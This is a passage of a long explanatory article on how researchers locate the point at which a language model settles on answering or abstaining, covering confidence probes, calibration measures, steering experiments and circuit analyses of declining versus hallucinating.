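# When a language model decides that it knows the answer

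## What it means for a model to decide that it knows

A large language model answers a question by writing text one small piece at a time. If it did not learn the needed fact in training, it may say that it does not know, or it may write something fluent but false, which researchers call a hallucination. In many experiments, researchers have looked inside models for the point at which the outcome is settled. They have placed it before the model writes anything, at the answer itself, just after the answer, or partway through a long stretch of reasoning. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the words "decides" and "when", which each have more than one meaning here.

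SimpleQA, a difficult set of about 4,000 factual questions, includes "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gives the award for work on neural networks and related kinds of computing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA to test whether models act on their own confidence. The award question is a useful example because a model's training data may well include the name Frank Rosenblatt many times but the list of winners hardly at all.

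### From the prompt to the first word

A model works on tokens, which are strings of characters that may be whole words, punctuation marks or meaningless fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then turns each number into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers adjusted during training.

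What happens next is much the same in all current models, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out in detail. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention block brings in information from the current position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block then transforms what has arrived at that position. Both blocks add their output to the running vector. If h is the vector, a the attention output and f the feed-forward output, then at layer l

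hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a large matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. The software around the model either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

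Attention never looks ahead. At the token "Rosenblatt" the model has no access to "2010", which comes later. Only the last position of the prompt has access to the whole of it, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the output at that position also determines the next token. Suppose the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model replies with the name and a line break. Tokenizers differ, but one might cut the text like this:

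| Token in the text | Name of the position | Token that the model produces from here |
|---|---|---|
| the colon after "Answer" | last prompt token | "Mich" |
| "Mich" | commitment step: the substance of the answer first appears | "io" |
| "io" | | "Sug" |
| "Sug" | | "eno" |
| "eno" | last answer token | a line break |
| the line break | post-answer token | whatever follows |

The right-hand column runs one step ahead of the left because the model computes each token it writes at the position before it. It therefore computes "Mich" at the colon. In a chat system, the last prompt token is usually a formatting marker that opens the model's turn, and the model computes the first token of its response there.

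### Two kinds of time

"Early" can refer to layer depth, meaning how far through the network a computation has gone at one position, or to position in the text. The two are easy to confuse because papers use words like "before" and "emerges" for both.

Much happens across the layers at a single position, before the model has written a word. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a separate translator for each layer of eight models to predict the next token from the vector at that layer. They found three phases. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the network gathers candidate tokens, and the share of positions where the eventual winner already leads rises from 20% to 35%. The middle three fifths narrow down the candidates. The last fifth converts the winner into a form the output matrix can use.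 Judgements about correctness also appear only after some layers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried to predict from the last prompt token whether the coming answer would be right. Their predictions were poor in the early layers and stopped improving around the middle of the network.

Saying when something happens in the model therefore requires both a layer and a text position. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives both. In Gemma 3 27B, interventions on stated confidence worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the token just after the answer, and in layers 30 to 35 at a later colon, from which the model states how sure it is. While the model is writing, it runs every layer at one position before it starts on the next. Layer 40 at the colon before "Mich" therefore comes earlier than layer 5 at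 "Mich". Within the prompt the order is looser, since the model processes all the prompt's positions in parallel.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses "commitment step" for the token where the substance of an answer first appears. It reports that this is the very first token when instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions) give short answers. In that setting, "before the first word" and "at the answer" refer to the same computation. One researcher might read the middle layers at the colon that ends the prompt and report a signal that precedes the answer, while another reads the output probabilities there and reports what happens at the moment of answering. Both have studied one pass through the network at one position, so any difference in timing between their findings is a difference in depth in the network.

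The views differ only when the model writes other text before its answer. If it writes "The 2010 award went to Michio Sugeno", it chooses "The" at the last prompt token, the colon, and reaches the commitment step several tokens later. A reasoning model, which writes out long working before its final answer, may put hundreds of tokens between the two. It then makes sense to ask whether the model had already settled on a name or a refusal at the colon, or did so along the way.

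### Three senses of "deciding that it knows"

In the weakest sense, deciding that it knows means that the model carries a recognition signal, which is internal information about whether a question is familiar or answerable. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports such signals for people, films and other named things. The experiments used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations (the numbers inside it while it runs) into many separate directions. Some directions respond to names the model can recall facts about, and others to names it cannot.

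A stronger sense is confidence, an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. It comes in degrees and applies only to an answer or a set of possible answers.

In the strongest sense, deciding means committing to answer or to abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this commitment at the last prompt token. It takes the score of the highest-scoring token that would open anything other than an abstention and subtracts the score of the highest-scoring token that would open an abstention. The sign of this commit–abstain margin matched the model's eventual behaviour in 97.6% of cases.

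Each of the three can occur without the others. By the time a model has read as far as "Frank Rosenblatt Award", it may carry a signal that the name is familiar. It has not yet reached the year, on which the winner depends, so there is no particular answer to be confident in and nothing yet to commit to. A recognition signal can also be there at the end of the prompt and fail to control what follows. Nguyen and colleagues found that their margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, yet on average 27% of the unanswerable ones still came out on the side of answering. (The separation holds across the whole set, so it does not prove that the signal was present in each of those failures.)

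A model can have some confidence in an answer without remembering it. In the multiple-choice version of the question, the wrong options are Linus Pauling, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. A model with no memory of the award could rule out Pauling, a chemist, and Golden Gate, a strait, and arrive at a confidence of about 0.5 in Sugeno. Whether it should answer at that confidence depends on the threshold it is given. If told to answer only when more than 30% sure, it should answer, but if the threshold is 90%, it should abstain.

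A forced choice can make a model commit to an answer without recognition or confidence. If a prompt offers four options and requires a single number, the model will give one even if its confidence is no better than a guess. Models also do this when they aren't forced to choose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found reasoning models giving definite final answers to unanswerable questions after expressing uncertainty in their traces.

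A model's commitment to answering is also not always clear-cut. Suppose that at the colon the model gives a probability of 0.55 to "Mich" and 0.45 to a token that opens "I don't know". Greedy decoding will answer every time, while random sampling will abstain in nearly half the runs. The "decision" therefore depends partly on the software that picks the token, not only on the network. Most experiments in this field use greedy decoding, which hides this dependence but does not remove it.

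### How researchers read and change these signals

The usual instrument for reading a signal is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use one of the simplest kinds. They run the model on many questions, record the vector at the last prompt token, and sort the vectors by whether the answer turned out right. The average of the "right" group minus the average of the "wrong" group gives a direction w. The score of a new vector h is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint m between the two averages:

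score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Suppose the vectors had two numbers instead of thousands. If the right answers averaged (4, 3) and the wrong ones (0, 0), then w would be (4, 3), with length 5, and the midpoint would be (2, 1.5). A new question that yields the vector (5, 2) would score (3 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 5 = 2.7, on the side of success. One that yields (1, 1) would score −1.1.

Researchers commonly judge a set of such scores by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked question the model gets right scores higher than a randomly picked one it gets wrong. Suppose two questions answered correctly score 2.7 and 0.4, and three answered wrongly score 1.0, −0.5 and −1.1. The correctly answered question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect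 ranking gives 1. Calculating the AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, so a probe can have a high AUROC even if no one has decided what score counts as "knows".

A model is well calibrated if answers that it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If ten answers at 0.9 include seven correct ones, the gap is 0.2; if ten answers at 0.6 include six, the gap is zero; the ECE is 0.1. A well-calibrated model may still be unable to rank its correct answers above its incorrect ones, which is what AUROC measures. For example, a model that reports 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. In the abstention experiments of Kumaran and colleagues,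 GPT-4o's answer probabilities, after rescaling, had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. In the study of verbal confidence, the confidence that Gemma 3 27B stated did worse on both measures, at 0.12 and 0.71, though on a different task.

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The classifier sits outside the network and may have found a pattern that nothing downstream depends on. To test whether the model uses the information, an experimenter can steer it by adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. In the toy example, moving the vector (1, 1) two units along the direction w takes it to (2.6, 2.2) and raises its score from −1.1 to 0.9. If such a shift makes the model answer where it used to abstain, the direction has some causal effect on that choice. Kumaran and colleagues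 steered Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

### Abstention and safety refusal

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish abstention from safety refusal. A model abstains when it does not know enough to answer. Safety refusal depends instead on whether the request is harmful, so a model may refuse a request that it could fulfil. A model may begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't" both when it declines to name the 2010 winner, which is abstention, and when it declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, which is safety refusal. The literature uses these terms loosely, and *Do I Know This Entity?* uses "refuse" to mean abstain.

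Kirichenko and colleagues count as abstention any response that withholds a direct answer, including one that states a caveat or points out what is wrong with the question. They list six situations that call for abstention, and variants of the Rosenblatt question illustrate five of them. Nobody knows who will win in 2040. Asking who won in 1998 rests on a false premise, because the award dates from 2004. The latest winner may be more recent than the model's training data, and the most deserving winner is a matter of opinion. "Who won the award?" leaves it unclear which award the user means. In the sixth situation, the context lacks a necessary detail, as when someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight.

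The original question belongs to none of the six. It has a documented answer, so a model that abstains on it lacks a fact that others could supply. Experiments differ in how they label questions more than their titles suggest. Nguyen and colleagues label them by whether anyone could answer them from the information given, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues label them by whether the model under test got them right, so a signal that tracks one label may not track the other.

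### Four views of the timing

One view is that the decision comes before the first word, so the model's state at the last prompt token already indicates whether it will answer correctly or should abstain, and the text that follows carries this out. A second is that the decision comes with the answer, and the model's assessment of its answer forms at the tokens that carry the answer's substance or immediately after them. A third is that the answer settles partway through the reasoning, often at a single sentence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) locates that sentence by cutting the reasoning short at each step and forcing an answer. A fourth is that there is no single moment of decision. On this view, an answer that a probe can read from the model's state is poor evidence of a settled one, since the probe may be picking up the name the model is about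 to write and not the one it will end with. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports this in one of its settings.

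## The view that the verdict comes before the first word

According to this view, by the end of the question the model's internal state already contains an assessment of whether it can answer, in a form simple enough for a small classifier to detect. This is a stronger claim than that the prompt determines the response, which is always true under greedy decoding. A model given the Rosenblatt question twice will produce the same name, or the same statement that it doesn't know, both times. But the prompt could determine the response before the model has computed any such assessment, just as two numbers determine the result of a long division before anyone has worked it out.

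Evidence for this view has to show that predictions of a model's success draw on something in the model, and most of the dispute is about whether they do. Showing that success is predictable isn't enough. A teacher can often tell which exam questions a pupil will get wrong, and the pupil may have no idea.

### Asking before and asking after

Two measures from the AI company Anthropic started this line of work. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). To measure P(True), the experimenter shows the model a question and the answer it has already given, asks whether that answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "true". P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly,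 estimated from the question alone.

The models had no ready way to express P(IK), so Kadavath and colleagues trained them to. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from a model. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The researchers added a small extra output to the model and trained it, along with the rest of the network, to predict these labels at the question's last token. The best possible prediction for that question is 20/30, or 0.67. This definition counts lucky guesses as knowledge. In an example the researchers credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could reach about 0.75 by naming numbers at random.

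On new questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and 0.606 on supplying the last word of a story passage. Calibration worsened more than ranking did. P(IK) was low for almost all the story passages, whether or not the model could supply the last word.

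P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, or a useful hint for a word problem, although the training had used questions alone. P(IK) therefore depends on more than the topic. But a question with the answer attached is easier for any model, so this result leaves open whether P(IK) measures what this particular model knows. The training also changed the whole network, so the results show that a model can learn to judge its chances before answering, but not that it was already doing so. Most later studies leave the model unchanged and train only the probe.

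### Reading knowledge from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, took this approach and moved the reading point earlier, to the name of the person or thing in question. Their probe, KEEN, works on a sentence such as "This document describes Napoleon". It takes the vectors at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the network, then rescales and averages them into a single vector z. The score is

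σ(θ · z)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Gottesman and Geva chose the weights θ so that the score came as close as possible to the share of questions about Napoleon that the model answers correctly. They used 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each, and tested the probe on subjects it had not met in training.

Across six models, the scores correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Probes trained on model-written biographies did a little better at predicting the share of true claims in them, at 0.66 to 0.77. KEEN might, however, be measuring how famous the subject is. Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page correlated with question-answering accuracy at only 0.32 or less, but raw page views are a crude measure of fame. Gottesman and Geva report in a footnote that a logarithmic version with a threshold reached 0.65 for biographies by the model Vicuna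 13B, against 0.66 for KEEN, though KEEN was better in every other setting.

Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. They trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about selected subjects, and the KEEN scores of those subjects rose, while the scores of other subjects tended to fall. The training did not change how famous any subject was, so the score must depend partly on what the model has learned.

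KEEN, however, measures a recognition signal rather than evaluating individual questions, so it would give the Frank Rosenblatt Award the same score whichever year the user asked about.

### A question-only probe, step by step

A model cannot reach a verdict on a particular question until it has read the whole question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore took their readings at the last prompt token, in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

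To get labels, they gave each model three worked examples and then a TriviaQA question, and marked its most probable answer right or wrong against the reference answer. "I don't know" counted as wrong. In the same run they saved the vectors at every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. From these they computed the direction w described earlier, which runs from the average "wrong" vector to the average "right" one. They used 10,000 questions to pick the layer where this direction best separated right from wrong, then fitted the direction again on other TriviaQA questions. They also applied the trivia direction, unchanged, to five other sets of questions.

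They also tested two other methods for comparison. The first was a classifier trained on the same right-or-wrong labels but given only the text of the question, as 3,072 numbers from a separate OpenAI embedding model (a model that turns text into vectors). The second was the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that each model stated when asked. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

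| Test questions | Probe on the model's activations | Classifier on the question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
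| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible version built from decision trees beat it for all six. Predicting a model's trivia score therefore doesn't require looking inside the model. Outside TriviaQA, the text classifier did much worse, while the probe still did well on cities and birth years. On Olympic medals, the probe's lead shrank, and for Qwen 2.5 7B it disappeared.

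The probe failed on GSM8K, even with more training questions. The trivia direction worked well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone were not the obstacle. GSM8K's word problems require several steps, and whatever in the activations marks a remembered fact seems not to mark a calculation that the model has yet to carry out.

The best layer was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, but the choice among layers beyond the middle made little difference on trivia. The choice of layer mattered more on simple sums, where layer 32 of the 70B model gave an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.84 at layer 76.

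Some of the models replied "I don't know" despite a prompt that called for an answer. These questions scored lower on the probe than questions where the model tried and failed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had labelled such replies as wrong, which partly explains the low scores, but not why they were lower than those of other wrong answers. The direction seems to capture something like confidence, although only experiments on the circuits involved could show that it causes the reply. For Mistral 7B, the birth years of Darwin and Einstein, which it got right, had the highest scores. A. A. Milne's birth year also scored high, but the model's answer was off by ten years.

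Another result counts against calling the signal a verdict. Turning a score into "I can answer this" requires a cut-off, and a cut-off learned from trivia often failed elsewhere. For Ministral 8B, the probe ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy on them was 0.50 with the trivia cut-off. Accuracy rose to 0.77 when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on city questions. P(IK) had the same calibration problem. The ordering of questions from safer to riskier carries over to new material, but without a fixed point at which the model knows enough.

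### Programming, and putting the question to the model

A short factual answer may begin with the next token, but a program can run to hundreds, so predicting its success from the prompt is a harder test of the view. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests. The model solved 40% on the first attempt. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted which tasks it would solve with an AUROC of 0.881.

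Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, and predicting from prompt length alone scored 0.657. To remove the influence of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line relating each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation vector to prompt length, then subtracted the line's prediction from that number. The probe still scored 0.842. He read activations from only the top eight of the model's 36 layers, and results barely differed among them, so the experiment doesn't show how early in the network the signal appears.

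All these probes must be trained on examples of the model's successes and failures. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no such examples. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately and instruct it to reply only "Yes" or "No". They don't generate the reply. They apply the softmax function to the scores of just those two words at the last token of the prompt, and use the resulting probability of "Yes" as the model's confidence that it can answer the question.

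Chen and colleagues also do this calculation at earlier layers and tokens and average the results, giving the most weight to the last layer and last token. A position at distance d from the end gets a weight proportional to exp(−αd²), where α sets how fast the weights fall. With three layers and α = 0.5, the weights are 0.57 for the last layer and 0.35 and 0.08 for the two before it, going backwards. If "Yes" has probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 at those layers, in the same order, the weighted average is 0.71.

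For the smallest of their three models, Phi-3-mini, this "internal confidence" had an AUROC of 0.647 on TriviaQA and 0.607 on science questions. The plain probability of "Yes" at the last layer and token did just as well, at 0.649 and 0.613, but was close to chance on GSM8K, at 0.533. These signals are weak compared with a trained probe's, but they don't rely on a classifier that could have learned the quirks of a dataset. But a model may still say "Yes" just because a question looks easy.

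### What the model will do, and whether it will be right

The view also has to account for a negative result. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the prompt's final token to predict many features of the model's response. In their main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote out an explanation before answering. They used a probe's prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold, which they set on separate data so that at least 90% of the predictions they used should be right.

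Before the model wrote any of its explanation, the probes could often predict which option it would pick on a multiple-choice question. On ARC, a set of science exam questions, they predicted the choice correctly 88% of the time even without the confidence threshold. They could also predict some failures to follow a required format and, on about 4% of questions, whether the answer would be low-confidence. For abstention, they made confident predictions on 44% of the questions in one dataset, SelfAware, and 15% in another, and over 90% of these predictions were correct. But when Ashok and May used the probes to predict whether the model's multiple-choice answer would be wrong, the probes did little better than chance.

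They suggest that a probe can find only what the model encodes, and that a model without the relevant knowledge cannot recognise its error. That fits a model that is sincerely mistaken, but it fits less well with the trivia results, where a lack of knowledge was detectable. The format may explain part of the difference. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple choice because a model can guess correctly without knowing the answer, which makes the labels less reliable. The explanation may matter too, since Ashok and May found their probes less reliable for longer responses. Neither point seems enough to explain why a strong signal in one case is almost absent in the other. The safer reading is that the end of the prompt reveals more about what the model will do than about whether it will be right.

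### Difficulty or self-knowledge?

Kadavath and colleagues had already raised the main objection in a footnote. A model trained to predict its own success might be learning how hard questions are in general. Everyone finds Einstein's birth year easier than an obscure wrestler's. A probe that detects fame or difficulty in the activations will predict success quite well, and so would a probe on another model. In that case the activations contain a description of the question but no verdict about what this model knows.

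Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a model's correctness can be predicted from the question alone. They used a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold many facts, and trained a classifier on its output to predict when Llama 3 8B would be right. Across six datasets, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. Such a classifier can use several shortcuts. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the subject of a question helps predict whether the model will be right. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck. Some datasets list only one of several correct answers. If the reference answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field is physics, a model that answers mathematics is marked wrong for a reason unrelated to its knowledge.

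The problem was worst on ParaRel, a set of factual questions grouped by subject, where the small embedding model scored 0.826 and a probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.888, only 0.06 better. When Seo and colleagues drew the training and test questions from different subjects, the scores fell to 0.576 and 0.703, and the probe's lead doubled to 0.13. So a good part of the probe's original score came from the subject matter, but not all of it. They treat the lead as the model's self-awareness, which is generous, since a tiny embedding model may not detect cues to difficulty that a larger one would.

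The same study explains why predicting abstention on SelfAware proves little. That dataset labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable, and no model can answer them, whatever it has learned. A probe can therefore predict many of those abstentions by recognising the kind of question.

Di Cicco's control for prompt length is a weak answer to this objection. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) also used LiveCodeBench, but with other models, and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. For the three smaller models, a classifier using only how often each word occurs in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, while length alone gave about 0.6. Probes on activations scored 0.81 to 0.91. Most of what a probe can predict about code may therefore be predictable from the wording of the task, which a control for length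 does not remove.

Testing on new datasets is a better control, but an incomplete one. The text classifier in the table failed on other datasets because it had learned patterns specific to TriviaQA, while the probe's success on cities shows that it had learned something more general. That could be how well known the subject is. Questions about obscure towns and obscure politicians are hard for every model, so a probe that detected obscurity would also work on new datasets.

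Transfer between tasks doesn't prove that a probe measures correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where a model misjudges its own answer. Probes trained on correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. In four models of up to 14 billion parameters, the part of the signal that transferred between mathematics and factual recall tracked the model's judgement. This weakens the case for using such probes to detect lies or errors. It is less of a problem for the view that the verdict comes first, because a verdict is the model's opinion and may be mistaken. However, a model can endorse only an answer that already exists, so the result applies at best by analogy to probes that use only the question.

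Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions, with students' results showing how hard each one was for humans. Linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt recovered this human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, with 0.88 for human difficulty in competition mathematics and 0.58 for difficulty estimated from the performance of language models. Any correctness probe could therefore draw on general difficulty. Yet in the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, probes trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. These probes were detecting something beyond what students find hard, though it could still be what language models in general find hard.

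One way to test this objection is to use one model's activations to predict another model's success. Kadavath and colleagues tried a version of this with two models of similar ability but different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success. But *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that, after training on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B was no better than Qwen2.5 72B at predicting Llama's successes.

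Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran the most careful test of this kind. They used three models of similar size (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B), each reading only the question. To predict whether a model would answer correctly, they trained probes on its own activations and on those of the other models, then compared its own probe with the best of the others. Over full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But the models succeeded and failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on another model could do well by detecting whether that other model would succeed. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions in this subset, the model's own probe did better in all nine comparisons. Its lead appeared between a quarter and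 two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. In mathematics it had no lead at any depth.

For factual recall, this answers the objection in principle, because the activations do contain some information specific to the model, though only a little. When the researchers added a larger model as a possible outsider, Gemma's lead on TriviaQA, averaged over layers, was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap between the best outsider's score and a perfect one. Those two numbers imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outsider and 0.53 for Gemma's own probe. At the best layers the lead reached 0.08. These figures come from questions on which similar models differ. Such questions are borderline and hard to predict by any means, so self-knowledge isn't necessarily this weak elsewhere, but the figures do show that an AUROC of 0.8 on ordinary trivia is a poor measure of how much self-knowledge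 a model has.

A probe trained on trivia fails on word problems, but Lugoloobi and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.85 with probes trained on mathematics. So the signal exists for mathematics, but Ashuach and colleagues' comparison suggests that it carries more information about the problem than about the model solving it.

The signal that a linear probe can detect before a model starts writing also weakens as models reason for longer. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high increased its accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0%, by majority vote over five attempts, but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of that loss, reaching 0.76, but it did much worse than the linear one at predicting the model's success rate on the competition problems.

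## How a model weighs answering against declining

Probes that read only the question show that a model's activations carry some information about whether it will answer correctly, but not how that information could make the model decline. Some part of the network has to detect whether the model has the relevant facts, and that part has to influence the first word of the response. Since 2024, researchers have found candidate mechanisms for both, beginning with the way models process names.

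### Familiar and unfamiliar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* tested two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, on basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. The researchers asked each model for several facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then applied sparse autoencoders to the vector at the last token of each name and looked for features (single directions in the activations) that were active for one group but not the other.

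The researchers scored each feature by the difference between how often it was active on known names and how often it was active on unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9. To find features that weren't specific to one kind of name, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four kinds. The top-ranked feature for unknown names was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

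Next, the researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name direction, the model declined almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no component could write along that direction, it declined much less often. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. The unsteered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, while the steered model made up an answer. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the running vector, and had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These results show that the direction can control whether the model declines, but not that it does so at its ordinary strength.

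The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had no chat training, yet the features they found changed the chat model's behaviour. Chat training therefore seems to have linked an existing recognition signal with declining to answer, rather than created a new one.

The signal also affects recall. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and in Gemma 2 2B some of the later heads carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction weakened their attention even to known names. Treating a name as unfamiliar may therefore make the model more likely to decline and also reduce what it retrieves, so the cases for answering and declining are not independent.

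### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models. The researchers broke the model's computation on individual prompts into features and traced how these features raise or lower one another's activity. They found that the model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features is already active when a question arrives. It answers only if something suppresses those features.

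Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the name is unfamiliar to Claude. The chat format alone activates the "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names reinforce them. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. The features that favour declining have a stronger effect, so Claude's reply begins with an apology.

If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, the chat format and the word "sport" have the same effects. But Jordan's name also activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, so nothing counteracts the push towards naming a sport, and Claude answers "Basketball".

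To test this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features while Claude processed the question about Batkin, and Claude replied that he plays chess. But in the reverse test, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

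The same circuit can produce hallucinations without any intervention. "Known entity" features respond to a familiar name, whether or not the model knows the fact that the user wants. If Claude recognises a name but knows little else about the person, these features may still suppress the default of declining, and Claude writes something plausible. When the researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined. The Rosenblatt question could lead to the same mistake, because the name is familiar and the winner is obscure.

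### The margin as a sum

Recognising a name is only one possible reason to answer. Nguyen and colleagues started from the model's choice of first word and looked for the parts of the network that contribute to it. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions that nobody can answer yet, such as unsolved research problems. In SQuAD 2.0, some questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents, and one of those facts is missing from the unanswerable ones.

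The commit–abstain margin depends on a division of the vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, including "I", "Sorry", "Unclear" and "Cannot". Every other token counts as a commitment to answer. With c and a for the top-scoring token of each kind, and z for a token's score, the margin is

Δ = z(c) − z(a)

A positive margin favours answering. Each score is the product of the final running vector and a vector u that belongs to the token. Since the running vector is itself a sum, so is the margin:

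Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ, where each v = (u(c) − u(a)) · (the component's output)

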